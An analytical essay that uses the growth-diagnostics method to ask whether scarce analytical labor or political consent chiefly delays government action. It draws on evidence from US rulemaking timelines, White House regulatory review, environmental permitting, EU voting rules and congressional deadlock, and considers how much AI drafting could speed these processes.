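Development economists have looked for binding constraints in whole economies. In the 1990s many countries adopted reforms from a standard list of market reforms, with very uneven results. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised governments to start with the reform that would have the largest direct effect on growth, rather than working through the list.

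The reform that helps most may not address the worst-looking policy. In *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, Rodrik (2013) gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country, where abolishing the tax would do little for growth. Similarly, abolishing a government form that everyone hates will not speed up a decision if staff fill it in while the file is waiting for something else.

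Brazil and El Salvador show how economists test whether a shortage is a binding constraint. Both countries saved little and were growing slowly in the early 2000s despite major reforms. In Brazil, Hausmann and colleagues found signs that low saving was limiting growth. The country had borrowed heavily abroad, paid very high interest rates and grew faster whenever foreign money became easier to get. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks were lending spare money to firms in neighboring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent much more money home, domestic saving fell by almost as much and investment hardly changed. More savings would probably have helped Brazil but done little for El Salvador.

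A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. Rodrik warns that if a country is short of savings, reforms that make investment more attractive will push interest rates up further. Similarly, the deputy's ten-month pile built up because the agency made drafting easier when it was short of review time.

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) explains how to make such a diagnosis persuasive. Its approach includes four tests, which Lippolis lists in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (2022). A constraint is likely to be binding if it has a high "shadow price", meaning that loosening it slightly would be worth a lot, whether or not anyone can buy that change. It is also likely to be binding if changes in it noticeably change the outcome, if people try to get around it, and if those who depend on it least do better than others. All four tests have rough equivalents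 in government.

| Test | If cognitive labor is the binding constraint | If consent is the binding constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A high price for loosening it | Agencies pay for overtime and consultants, and applicants offer to fund more reviewers | Sponsors give up parts of a bill, or promise other favors, to win votes |
| Results when it loosens | Decisions come sooner when skilled staff arrive | Decisions come sooner when an opponent leaves office or changes sides |
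| Efforts to get around it | Officials copy another country's rule or an industry standard | Presidents issue orders instead of seeking statutes |
| Success among those who need it least | Simple measures move fast, even if people oppose them | Unopposed measures move fast, even if they are technical |

It is harder to tell what is scarce in government than in a market, where prices show it. A company short of engineers can raise their pay, but a civil service pay scale may keep an economist's salary fixed while the backlog of work grows. Politicians often bargain for consent in private, so an observer may not know whether a clause was dropped from a bill to win three votes or because its drafter found a mistake.

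Even when prices are visible, they may not show which constraint is binding. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, reviewed 55 studies that used growth diagnostics. More than 40 percent identified electricity as a binding constraint, but high electricity prices were not necessarily a sign of one. Shortages weren't clear evidence either, because growth itself increases demand for electricity. Tanzania's economy had been growing by more than 7 percent a year with an electrification rate of only 24 percent. Similarly, an agency's backlog can come from a surge in new cases, even while the agency is deciding more cases than ever.

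Results at agencies that have gained or lost staff are better evidence than prices. Rodrik adds that a constant cannot explain a change. If the comment period has stayed the same length while rulemaking has slowed, it did not cause the slowdown, though it may still be why no ordinary rule takes only a week.

A change that has no effect is harder to interpret. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani describe how average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, while incomes on average did not rise to match. Skills may not have been the binding constraint, or the schools may not have taught many skills. Santos and Hani cite a study of ten countries by Kaffenberger and Pritchett. In six of them, at least half the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. Similarly,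 if an agency buys AI and still takes as long to make rules, the need for consent may be holding them up, or the software may be doing little of the cognitive labor.

Workarounds often avoid both analytical work and political opposition. An agency that issues informal guidance instead of a binding rule avoids months of analysis and a comment period in which opponents could organize. If the agency had already finished a draft of the rule before turning to guidance, it was probably not short of people to write one.

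If a resource is the bottleneck, decisions that need little of it should move fastest, and the best way to test this is to compare very different kinds of decision. A change in a tax rate may take one line of text and a year of argument, while a correction to a technical standard may take months of testing but get no attention outside the industry. The tax change should move faster than the correction if labor is scarce, and more slowly if consent is. However, politicians may start on contested measures only when they expect to win, which would make consent look easier to get than it is.

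None of these signs is conclusive. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner describe the method in Bayesian terms, with each piece of evidence shifting a prior probability. Suppose somebody starts with even odds that labor is the binding constraint in an agency. Suppose also that agencies hire consultants in 80 percent of cases where labor is the binding constraint and 40 percent where it is not. Learning that the agency has hired consultants then raises the probability from 50 to 67 percent. Lippolis notes that in practice economists using growth diagnostics do not directly calculate such probabilities.

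That leaves plenty of room for judgment. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, complains that almost any issue can be made to look like a major constraint in some context. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on more than a decade of practice, report that a shortage of finance is particularly hard to disprove. Consent may be as hard to rule out as a constraint on government, because every decision needs some consent, and someone could always have given it sooner.

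The binding constraint can also change. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues think that growth had made its weak institutions increasingly harmful. Similarly, if approvals take up half of the 48 months needed to make a rule and thinking takes up the rest, using AI to do the thinking ten times as fast would raise the approvals' share of the total time to over 90 percent.

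There may be no single binding constraint. Lippolis cites an objection by the economist Rodriguez, who asks why a government should remove one constraint when it could halve two. If half of the 48-month rule's time went to thinking and half to getting approval, halving both would cut the total to 24 months, the same as making the thinking instant.

Aghion and Durlauf, also cited by Lippolis, point out that growth diagnostics cannot deal with cases in which supply and demand are both missing. An agency may have nobody to analyze a problem and no minister who would act on the analysis. If it only hires analysts, nobody reads their reports, and if it only gains a committed minister, there is nothing ready to sign. Trying either change alone would therefore make the shortage it addressed seem never to have been the problem.

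## Records of where the time goes in regulations and permits

US agencies mostly do not know how much of the time a regulation takes is spent on thinking, or on waiting for someone to do the thinking. For its 2009 study, GAO asked four agencies how they had spent their time on particular rules, and none had a record of the staff hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a labor-reporting system, but its officials said the data were unreliable and did not separate rulemaking from other duties. A division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had tried logging hours for each rule, then gone back to broad categories. Agencies do have dates, such as when a draft went to the lawyers and when it came back.

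### Sixteen rules from start to finish

GAO chose 16 significant rules from 2006 to 2008, four each from the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the SEC. They took just over four years on average from the start of the rulemaking to publication of the final rule, with a range of about one year to nearly 14. The SEC's four rules averaged just over one year, Transportation's just over three, the EPA's five and a half and the FDA's seven. These averages are only a rough guide because agencies issued more than 7,000 rules in that period. Some of the smaller rules took as long as the major ones, so a rule's economic size did not explain much of the variation.

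An FAA rule on human space flight has one of the clearest sets of dates. It sets training and medical standards for crews and requires operators to warn passengers in writing about the risks.

| Dates | Days | Who had the draft |
|---|---|---|
| March 22 to July 28, 2005 | 128 | FAA staff, lawyers and managers |
| July 28 to September 23 | 57 | Office of the Secretary of Transportation |
| September 23 to September 28 | 5 | On its way to OIRA |
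| September 28 to December 22 | 85 | OIRA |
| December 22 to December 29 | 7 | Awaiting publication as a proposal |
| December 29 to March 24, 2006 | 85 | The public, then FAA staff |
| March 24 to May 26 | 63 | FAA staff and managers |
| May 26 to August 29 | 95 | Office of the Secretary of Transportation |
| August 29 to November 9 | 72 | OIRA |
| November 9 to December 15 | 36 | Awaiting publication as a final rule |

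The Secretary's office and OIRA had the draft for 309 of the 633 days, or 49 percent. OIRA had it twice, for a total of 157 days, and made no changes either time. The FAA alone had the draft for 191 days. If software had done the FAA's work in those days instantly, the rule would still have taken 442 days.

That looks like a rule waiting for consent, although a backlog in the two offices would look the same. The dates also begin only after an FAA team had agreed on a preliminary draft, so they leave out most of the earlier research and writing. In most of the 16 cases, preparing the proposal took at least as long as going from the proposal to the final rule.

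The SEC got its approvals much faster. Its commissioners voted on each of the four rules twice, as a proposal and as a final rule, and all eight votes came 12 to 26 days after staff formally recommended the draft. Several people had to agree each time, but they voted at a scheduled meeting instead of passing the file from one office to the next. The comparison favors the SEC, because staff may wait to recommend a draft until they expect it to pass. The SEC was also exempt from OIRA review at the time, and three of its four rules only created options for companies.

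### What the name of a stage can hide

The slowest of the 16 rules reorganized the leaflets that tell doctors how to prescribe a drug. The FDA's drug center held its first focus group in 1992, the agency published a proposal in December 2000, and the center approved a final draft in August 2003. That October, the draft went to the FDA's chief counsel for a federalism analysis, a study of how the rule would affect the states. The agency approved the draft 13 months later.

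AI can do legal analysis quickly. But the published rule also set out the FDA's view that federal law overrode six categories of lawsuits that patients could bring against drug companies under state law. Taking that position is partly a political choice. The dates don't show how many of the 13 months the lawyers spent on research and how many they or their superiors spent arguing over whether to take it.

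OIRA then had the draft for 81 days, asked the FDA to withdraw it, got it back a week later and kept it for another 284 days. The changes GAO found were small. For example, the FDA deleted an estimate of how many people would apply for new drugs and raised its count of affected small firms.

For an EPA rule on drinking water, by contrast, cognitive labor looks like the binding constraint, at least up to the proposal. Chlorine and other disinfectants can leave harmful byproducts in the water, and in September 2000 an advisory committee signed an agreement in principle on how to limit them. Even with much of the agreement in place, the EPA still took almost three years to publish a proposal, which came out a month after the agency finished its economic analysis. The EPA spent more than $13 million on expert panels, public meetings, travel and analysis for this rule and six related ones.

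The cause of the final rule's delay is harder to identify. In February 2005, 18 months after the proposal, the EPA received notice of a planned lawsuit over the delay. In November it agreed to finish by December, and it signed the rule on December 15. The threat of a lawsuit did not make the analysis easier. It may have led the EPA to give the rule priority, which would mean staff time was short, or it may have forced managers to make a decision they had been avoiding.

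Sometimes the records don't show what staff were doing. The FAA proposed a safety rule for sightseeing flights in October 2003, and its team reached preliminary agreement on a final version one day short of two years later. GAO's timeline has no entries for the period in between. Staff could have been reading comments or working on something else, since managers often set a rule aside when Congress gives them a more urgent job.

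When officials could estimate working time, it was modest. A formal analysis of uncertainty for a rule on the fuel economy of light trucks took one full-time analyst about six weeks. NHTSA did it after choosing its preferred option, so it could not have affected the choice. EPA officials said that a cost-effectiveness analysis for the drinking water rule had taken a month or two and had been of limited use in picking an option. FDA and SEC officials said that getting the White House budget office's permission to collect information could add a year or more, so some agencies made do with information they already had.

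Opposition can also create analytical work. In 2024 the EPA lowered its annual limit on fine particulate matter, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. The change took about three years, drew about 700,000 comments and required a preamble of about 200 pages. Writing the preamble was cognitive labor, and AI could have saved the EPA a good deal of it. But the preamble was that long partly because the agency expected opponents to challenge the limit in court. A timesheet would count all of this work as cognitive labor, although a less contested limit would have required less of it.

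### Why the averages differ so much

Other researchers have looked at many more rules and reached very different conclusions about how long a rule takes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found a median of 401 days and concluded that the process was fast enough. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), put the average at 2.4 years and called the delays excessive. Both used the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of the rules its agencies are working on.

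| Study | Rules | When the clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 significant rules, 2006–2008 | When the agency estimates that it began | Mean of just over 4 years |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First entry in the Unified Agenda | Median of 401 days |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules over more than 20 years | First entry in the Unified Agenda | Mean of 2.4 years |

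Part of the gap exists because one figure is a median and the other is a mean. If five rules take one, one, one, two and ten years, the median is one year and the mean is three. The times for real rules are similarly lopsided. In Cato's sample, 46 percent took less than a year, but 40 of the 361 took more than five years and six of those took more than ten.

The median also depends on which agencies are in the sample. Cato found that the agency running Medicare and Medicaid typically needed just over a year, and the EPA's air office two and a half years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, finished only four major rules in the period, and they took a decade on average. Cato's sample includes 22 rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal, and leaving them out raises the median to 440 days.

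Start dates can change the result even more. NHTSA began studying crash recorders for cars in 1991. It rejected petitions for a rule in 1998 and 1999, received a third in 2001, published a proposal in June 2004 and finished the rule in August 2006. The rule took 15 years counting from the first studies, about five from the third petition, or a little over two from the proposal. The 15-year count includes years when the agency had decided against a rule, so more drafters would not have sped it up then, while the two-year count leaves out almost all the work of preparing the rule.

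All three studies count only finished rules. Rules that opponents kill never enter the averages, so an agency that gave up whenever anybody objected would look fast. A rule that survives a long fight adds nothing to the averages until it is finished, and then adds all its years at once. OSHA's standard on silica dust, for example, took over 19 years. Public Citizen reported that economically significant rules took a record 3.4 years in 2015 and 3.8 in the first part of 2016. Some of that increase may have come from agencies finishing long-disputed rules, rather than from new rules slowing down.

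Public Citizen also found that economically significant rules took 41 percent longer than the average rule, and pointed to the cost-benefit analysis and White House review they require. That may well be right, but an industry also has a reason to fight a rule that would cost it $500 million. Expensive rules need both more analysis and more agreement, so comparing them with cheaper rules can't show how much of the delay comes from each.

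The same problem affects advance notices, in which an agency asks for comments before writing a proposal. Economically significant rules with this step took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without it. In Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, the law professor Dan Farber points out that the notice may have caused the delay or may just be a sign that the agency expected a complicated or contentious rule. Farber divides the possible causes of slow rulemaking into technical, procedural and political ones, and says there is no hard evidence on how much each contributes.

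### Whether more procedure made rules slower

Many legal scholars believe that rulemaking has "ossified". They argue that since the mid-1970s, courts, presidents and Congress have demanded so much analysis and explanation that agencies can no longer issue the rules they need in a reasonable time. If the scholars are right, the required cognitive labor causes a large part of the delay, and AI should help a lot.

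Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested this by comparing Department of the Interior rules from 1950 to 1975, before the supposed change, with those from 1976 to 1990. The evidence for ossification was mixed and fairly weak, and the department still issued large numbers of rules, relatively quickly, in the later period. Their earlier study of all active agencies from 1983 to 2006, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, although this effect seemed to fade or reverse as a proposal got older.

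These results count against the idea that required analysis is the main thing slowing agencies down, but they have a large gap. The Interior study relies on what the department published in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, where a rule normally first appears as a proposal, so it would miss an extra year spent preparing proposals to meet new requirements. Agencies might also have kept the time the same by hiring more people to meet the new demands.

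The law professor Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, that a great many experts on particular agencies consider ossification a serious problem. Their experience covers the early stages that published dates leave out. It is weaker evidence of how much time procedure adds, because someone whose rule has stalled may not know whether the required analysis or White House caution caused the delay.

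Politics affects the pace. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of rules from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when a statute also set a deadline. Single-party control does not make it easier to estimate what a rule will cost. Cato's researchers saw a similar pattern after Congress passed major banking and health insurance laws in 2010. The administration had finished 61 major rules under them by the end of 2012. However, some of this speed may have come from extra labor, because agencies can move staff to the rules that the president cares about.

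Legal waiting periods are easier to measure. Major rules have a 60-day wait after publication. Together with a 60-day comment window, that wait makes up about 8 percent of the total time for a rule that takes four years to publish, and about 26 percent for one that takes 401 days, Cato's median. The waits take up a larger share of the time for faster rules, and that share would grow if AI shortened the other steps.

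Even these waits are not completely rigid. GAO said in a 2026 report that its earlier reviews had found that agencies under presidents of both parties frequently gave major rules an effective date earlier than the 60-day requirement allows.

### Controversy and workload at the White House

OIRA's reviews suddenly got longer in 2012, which lets researchers ask whether its staff had too much to read or did not want to approve the rules. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that works to improve government procedures, commissioned a study from the consultant Curtis Copeland. Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013) reported that the average review took 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. The number of reviews that ran past the 90-day limit rose from 68 in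 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*.

Copeland interviewed senior officials from 11 agencies and departments, who spoke anonymously. Shaffer (2013), in *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting*, summarized the reasons they gave for the longer reviews. Fear of issuing controversial rules in an election year came first. The others were coordination with other agencies, OIRA's reluctance to send rules back formally, and a smaller staff. Workload was part of the explanation, but not the main part. These officials had an interest in blaming the White House, which was holding their rules, but the timing supports them, because a gradual loss of staff would not normally make reviews almost three times as long within 18 months.

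The average kept rising after the November 2012 election. If it counts a review only when the review ends, the rules that OIRA held back during the campaign and released in 2013 would have raised that year's figure.

Review times for individual rules also suggest that workload does not fully explain how long reviews take. OIRA took 27 days to review NHTSA's proposed rule on the fuel economy of light trucks and only five to review the final version, a major rule with extensive analysis. NHTSA had a statutory deadline to meet. OIRA took 560 days to review the FDA's final rule on how companies should make dietary supplements, also a major rule. The supplement rule may have needed more reading, but it is very unlikely to have needed 100 times as much. During that review, OIRA staff met outside parties three times and the FDA sent in a second draft.

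Formal review takes up a small part of the total time for most rules. Farber compared Public Citizen's data with OIRA's review times for five years between 2002 and 2012 and found that review accounted for an average of 5.8 percent of the whole process for economically significant rules. An older study of 150 EPA rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

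These figures cover only the time after an agency officially submits its draft. Copeland's interviewees described informal reviews that lasted months or even years, and an agency may spend a long time preparing for objections it expects. In the official figures, all of this looks like time the agency spent developing the rule. The formal review can also be very long. OIRA held OSHA's proposed silica rule for more than two and a half years, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Weak Tea and Wide of the Mark*.

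The wait between OIRA's approval and publication shows political timing more clearly, because by then the agency has finished its analysis. An earlier Cato Institute article measured this wait for 491 major rules published from 2004 to 2014. It averaged just under 17 days overall, but about six at the State Department and almost 46 at the EPA. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA official, called the EPA's delay strategic, because the agency with the most controversial rules has the most reason to choose when to publish them. A senator accused the EPA of holding one proposal on power plants for 66 days to avoid a vote in Congress before an election. Whether or not the accusation is true, a month or two is short compared with the years that an EPA rule usually takes.

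### Environmental reviews and permits

Many roads, mines and power lines need a federal permit, and the agency must study the environmental effects before granting one. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) sets three levels of review. Projects with significant effects need an environmental impact statement, the most thorough level. If the effects are small or uncertain, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment, and routine actions can qualify for an exclusion that requires little analysis. Impact statements attract most of the attention but make up only about 1 percent of reviews.

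In *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the White House Council on Environmental Quality measured how long 1,903 environmental impact statements took, from the public notice that starts the process to the final document. The median fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Over the same period, the share completed within two years rose from 24 to 41 percent. Most of the drop in the median came by 2021, too early for AI drafting to explain it.

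In 2023 Congress set time limits. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) lists them as one year for an assessment and two for an impact statement, or three if the project is extraordinarily complex. The council thought it was too early to judge their effect because agencies had begun many of the recent statements before the limits existed. Limits can also change what the figures measure, since an agency with two years to finish has a reason to do more of its work before publishing the notice that starts that period.

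The council did not subtract pauses or try to identify what caused them. Work on a statement can stop because the agency has no biologist available, because the developer has changed the route, or because local residents object. A year of waiting while the developer looks for money therefore adds as much to the recorded duration as a year of work by a team of scientists.

The council's data on the time between a finished impact statement and the agency's decision on the project are easier to interpret, because the environmental analysis is complete by then. Agencies must generally wait 30 days before deciding, but the median wait was 2.8 months and the mean was 5.3 months. The council concluded that something other than its own rules was delaying the decisions. The extra time is still short compared with the two or three years the analysis had taken.

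The best evidence on the causes of delay comes from the US Forest Service, which keeps records of reviews at all three levels. In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) studied more than 41,000 of its decisions from 2004 to 2020. They built a statistical model to predict how long each decision took, using the level of review, the type of activity, the region and the year the project began. If the amount of analysis required were the main cause of delay, the level of review should have predicted the time fairly well.

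The type of review only loosely predicted how long it took. Impact statements generally took longer than assessments, and assessments longer than exclusions, but a surprising number of exclusions took longer than the median assessment, and many assessments took longer than the median impact statement. All the factors together explained only 25 percent of the variation. Review times also differed by region, although every region works under the same laws and regulations.

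Ruple and colleagues looked for other causes of delay in government audits, industry analysis and other research on the slowest kinds of project. They blame unstable budgets, staff turnover, a lack of expertise, slow replies from permit applicants and the demands of other laws. Fighting wildfires also drew money away from planning, and some oil projects stalled because of market conditions or the company's other priorities. The evidence for these causes is weaker than the statistics, because the Forest Service data do not record most of them. The 75 percent of variation that the model leaves unexplained could come from understaffed offices, local opposition and many other things.

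They recommend giving agencies more staff and steadier funding instead of cutting back the analysis. An article from the Environmental Law Institute argues that the main obstacle to building infrastructure is the enormous amount of agency resources spent on complying with NEPA under the threat of lawsuits. The two sides disagree about the solution, but both think that agencies are short of labor. That makes permits a more promising use for AI than contested regulations, although software cannot carry out wildlife surveys in the field or make oil companies reply to agencies.

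The threat of lawsuits complicates this, because agencies write more when people who don't consent might sue. Ruple and colleagues also found that fear of litigation produces unwieldy documents and causes delay, so agencies might use AI to write even longer documents.

Better information on the causes of delay may be coming. Agencies now have to explain to Congress why they missed a NEPA deadline, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* compiles their responses for the two years to June 2025. Unlike dates alone, these explanations could show whether a delay came from a vacant post, a dispute or a slow applicant. But agencies are explaining their own failures, and it is easier to tell Congress that an applicant was late than that no one at the agency wanted to sign off.

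## Why some laws pass faster than others

Legislatures are a good place to study how disagreement slows governments, because statutes depend on consent even more than regulations do. In the European Union, the amount of consent required varies by proposal. The European Commission proposes laws, and ministers from the member countries vote on them in the Council. Under the EU's treaties, some proposals need unanimity, while others need only a qualified majority, which in the 1970s and 1980s meant about five-sevenths of the weighted votes.

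### Voting rules in the European Union

*In the Shadow of the Vote* (Golub 1999) follows 1,141 directives that the European Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. A directive is a law that each member country must carry out through its own legislation. Golub used event history analysis, a statistical method that can include proposals still awaiting a decision, so the results reflect long deadlocks that had not ended. The sample leaves out 121 proposals that the Commission withdrew, some of which may have had no chance of passing.

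| Factor | Estimated change in time from proposal to adoption |
|---|---|
| Majority voting instead of unanimity, before 1979 | 74 percent shorter |
| Majority voting instead of unanimity, from 1979 | 13 percent shorter |
| European Parliament gets a second reading ("cooperation") | 147 percent longer |
| European Parliament can reject the law ("codecision") | 174 percent longer |
| One more proposal already pending | 0.7 percent shorter |
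| Greece, Spain and Portugal join | No clear effect |

If a directive took 1,000 days under unanimity before 1979, by these estimates a similar one would have taken about 260 days under majority voting. For proposals made from 1979 on, the figures rise to about 1,380 days under unanimity and 1,200 under majority voting. Golub blames Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and threatened to obstruct decisions until Britain got some of its money back. The voting rules had not changed, and it seems unlikely that directives suddenly needed four times as much analysis. But the estimate covers every proposal from 1979 to 1995, and Thatcher resigned in 1990, so it may also reflect other changes around 1979.

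The pace had changed just as sharply a few years earlier, again without a new treaty. Directives proposed in 1974 took a median of 1,177 days, compared with 236 for those proposed in 1978. Since 1966, governments had informally accepted that no country should be outvoted on its vital interests. At a 1974 summit in Paris, they informally agreed to renounce that understanding, according to *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024). The timing suggests that the governments' willingness to outvote each other mattered as well as the formal rule, though timing alone doesn't prove it.

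EU decisions did not detectably slow down when new countries joined, even though each newcomer gained a veto wherever the treaties required unanimity. Golub suggests that countries must largely accept existing EU policy before they can join, so they bring little new disagreement. That fits the veto-player model, in which adding a player who wants the same things as the others does not make decisions harder to pass. *Ideological congruency and decision-making speed* (Klüver and Sagarzazu, 2013) similarly argues that speed depends on how ideologically close the EU's institutions are, a factor that earlier researchers had largely neglected.

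Researchers agree that giving the European Parliament more say slows lawmaking, but they disagree about how much. König and Schulz (1997) found that Parliament's role and the voting rule affected speed far more than anything else they measured. But König (2007) examined all Commission proposals from 1984 to 1999 and found that Parliament's participation lengthened the process only modestly. Häge, in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, found that codecision more than doubled the time the Council took in the areas where the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 introduced it. Some of that extra time goes to writing and reading amendments.

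The effect of majority voting is harder to establish than Golub's figures suggest. Treaties keep unanimity for sensitive subjects such as tax, which might take longer under any voting rule. Häge concludes that the effect is practically impossible to identify because too few real cases differ only in the voting rule, and thinks this problem has probably affected earlier research too.

The backlog result bears more directly on cognitive labor. If the Council's officials had been short of time to read proposals, new ones should have taken longer when more were already waiting, as at the permit office. Instead they moved faster, and 50 more pending proposals would have cut the expected time by about 30 percent. Most of the backlog may have been deadlocked proposals that nobody was working on. Officials may also have handled new proposals first and left the old ones waiting, which would make an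 overloaded office look fast.

Golub did not measure how complicated each directive was, and counted time only from the Commission's formal proposal, after its staff had done much of the research and drafting. The model also left most of the variation in speed unexplained. The study is therefore good evidence that consent matters a great deal, but it can't show that consent matters more than analysis.

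### Deadlock in Congress

In *Stalemate* (2003), the political scientist Sarah Binder studied how often the US Congress fails to act at all. Binder used *New York Times* editorials to list the issues facing each two-year Congress, then counted how many still had no law when it ended. Deadlock was more common when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, when the House and the Senate were further apart on policy, and when Congress had fewer moderates. Binder later found that Congress had at times deadlocked on about three-quarters of the most prominent issues.

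All three factors make agreement harder without making a bill harder to write. But Binder did not compare them with a measure of how much analysis was ready. A newspaper can demand action on an issue long before anyone has drafted a workable bill, and that issue would still count as deadlocked.

### Attention, agreement and sudden change

*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) came closer to separating thinking from agreement. It distinguishes between the effort of getting people to agree, the effort of finding information, and what it calls cognitive costs, which arise because people have limited attention and may not notice that they need to decide anything.

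Between 1939 and 1950, Congress made only two very minor changes to Social Security, the US public pension program. Two presidents urged reform, commissions recommended it, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Congress had plenty of reports and drafts, although the war often drew attention elsewhere. When it finally acted, it raised benefits by 77 percent and greatly expanded the number of people covered.

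Jones and colleagues expected this pattern of long periods with little change and sudden large changes to be stronger wherever more people had to agree. They measured it with kurtosis, which is high when most changes are tiny and a few are huge. Kurtosis is based on how far each year's change is from the average change. It is the average of the fourth powers of these distances, divided by the square of the average of their squares. Taking fourth powers gives rare jumps far more weight than small changes.

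A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a budget alternately rises and falls by 5 percent, its yearly changes have a kurtosis of 1. If the budget stays the same for 24 years and then jumps in the 25th, the kurtosis of its yearly changes is about 23, whatever the size of the jump.

The researchers used more than 300,000 observations. They sorted news, hearings, orders and statutes into 19 subjects, such as health, and calculated how much each subject's share of each type of activity changed from year to year.

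| What changes | Who has to act | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in House, Senate and presidential elections | Individual voters | 3.7 to 5.9 |
| Stock prices | Individual traders | 7.6 |
| *New York Times* stories | Editors | 10.2 |
| Senate hearings | A committee | 28.4 |
| House hearings | A committee | 29.3 |
| Executive orders | The president | 9.8 |
| Statutes | Both chambers and the president | 23.8 |
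| Spending that Congress authorizes | Both chambers and the president | 85.3 |

The broad pattern fits their prediction. Kurtosis averages about 6 for elections, markets and news, about 23 for hearings and lawmaking, and about 72 for budgets. Within the middle group, however, the order contradicts the prediction, because hearings have higher kurtosis than lawmaking even though Congress needs much less agreement to hold a hearing than to pass a law.

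Jones and colleagues consider kurtosis a flawed measure because a few extreme values can dominate it, so they also fitted curves to the large changes in each series. This put news coverage, hearings, executive orders and statutes in the order they had predicted, with statutes the most prone to extreme jumps.

Executive orders and statutes make the most useful comparison because both set national policy, but a president can sign an order without asking Congress. The kurtosis of statutes is more than twice that of executive orders. This difference may reflect the need for consent, though the curve-fitting method found a much smaller gap. The comparison is also imperfect because presidents choose which subjects suit an order, and they still need agencies and government lawyers to cooperate.

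The design does not separate the difficulty of thinking from the difficulty of agreeing. To rank the institutions by how hard agreement is, Jones and colleagues had to assume that cognitive costs were about the same in each. If a newspaper can follow more subjects at once than a congressional committee can, some of the difference between them comes from attention rather than from the difficulty of agreeing. The jumps can also come from bandwagons, in which people act because others are acting. Kurtosis measures how unevenly change arrives, which is related to how long change is delayed but is not the same thing.

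AI might also not relieve a shortage of attention. Had such software existed in the 1940s, it could have sent every member of Congress a memo on pensions each morning, but the committee chair would still have had limited time for hearings. The memo might even have worsened the shortage by competing with other memos for members' attention.

Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, where the later stages of policymaking had more friction than the earlier ones. *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes* (Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues, 2017) compared budgets in Brazil, Turkey, Russia and Malta during more and less democratic periods, and found that budgets changed more abruptly in the less democratic ones. Dictatorships are a harder test for the theory because a ruler who needs fewer people's consent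 should be able to adjust spending gradually as conditions change.

Rulers without a free press or competitive elections may hear less about problems and be able to ignore them for longer. *Complexity, Capacity, and Budget Punctuations* (Epp and Baumgartner, 2017) found that extreme changes in spending were more likely in complex policy areas, while governments with more institutional capacity had steadier budgets. Both points suggest that limits on handling information matter, even where agreement is easy. But the dictators lacked honest reports and a reason to act on them, and more analysts would not have supplied either. *Democracy, Authoritarianism, and Policy Punctuations* (Jones, Epp and Baumgartner) adds that formal barriers, weak incentives, centralized power and poor information tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

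### Legislatures with more and fewer staff

A more direct test is what happens when a legislature loses analysts. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut the staff of House committees by about a third, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science. That Congress enacted about 330 laws, down from about 470 in the one before. In 1999 and 2000, however, Congress enacted 580 without having restored the staff.

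A count of laws is weak evidence either way, because it gives renaming a post office the same weight as overhauling welfare. The 1995 cuts also came just as Congress and the presidency came under the control of different parties. Still, it is hard to see how the number of laws could have risen so much if a shortage of staff had been limiting it.

Jesse Crosson and colleagues found in 2020 that members of Congress with more experienced legislative staff were better at moving their bills forward, especially if they chaired a committee. This may be partly because effective members attract better staff. Even if experienced staff do help individual members, Congress as a whole might not pass laws faster if everyone had them, because floor time is limited and one member's well-prepared bill may take the place of another's.

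State legislatures differ greatly in how much time and staff they have. California's legislators work full time and have a large professional staff, while New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year and gives most of them no staff of their own. Legislators who lack the time or staff to write a bill can copy one, so cognitive labor may not be the binding constraint even in New Hampshire. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislatures with less time and fewer staff were more likely to borrow text from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings businesses together with conservative state legislators.

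Copying another bill is one of the workarounds that point to a shortage of cognitive labor. The shortage then mostly affects who writes the bill and need not delay the law, because a borrowed bill can be ready the same afternoon.

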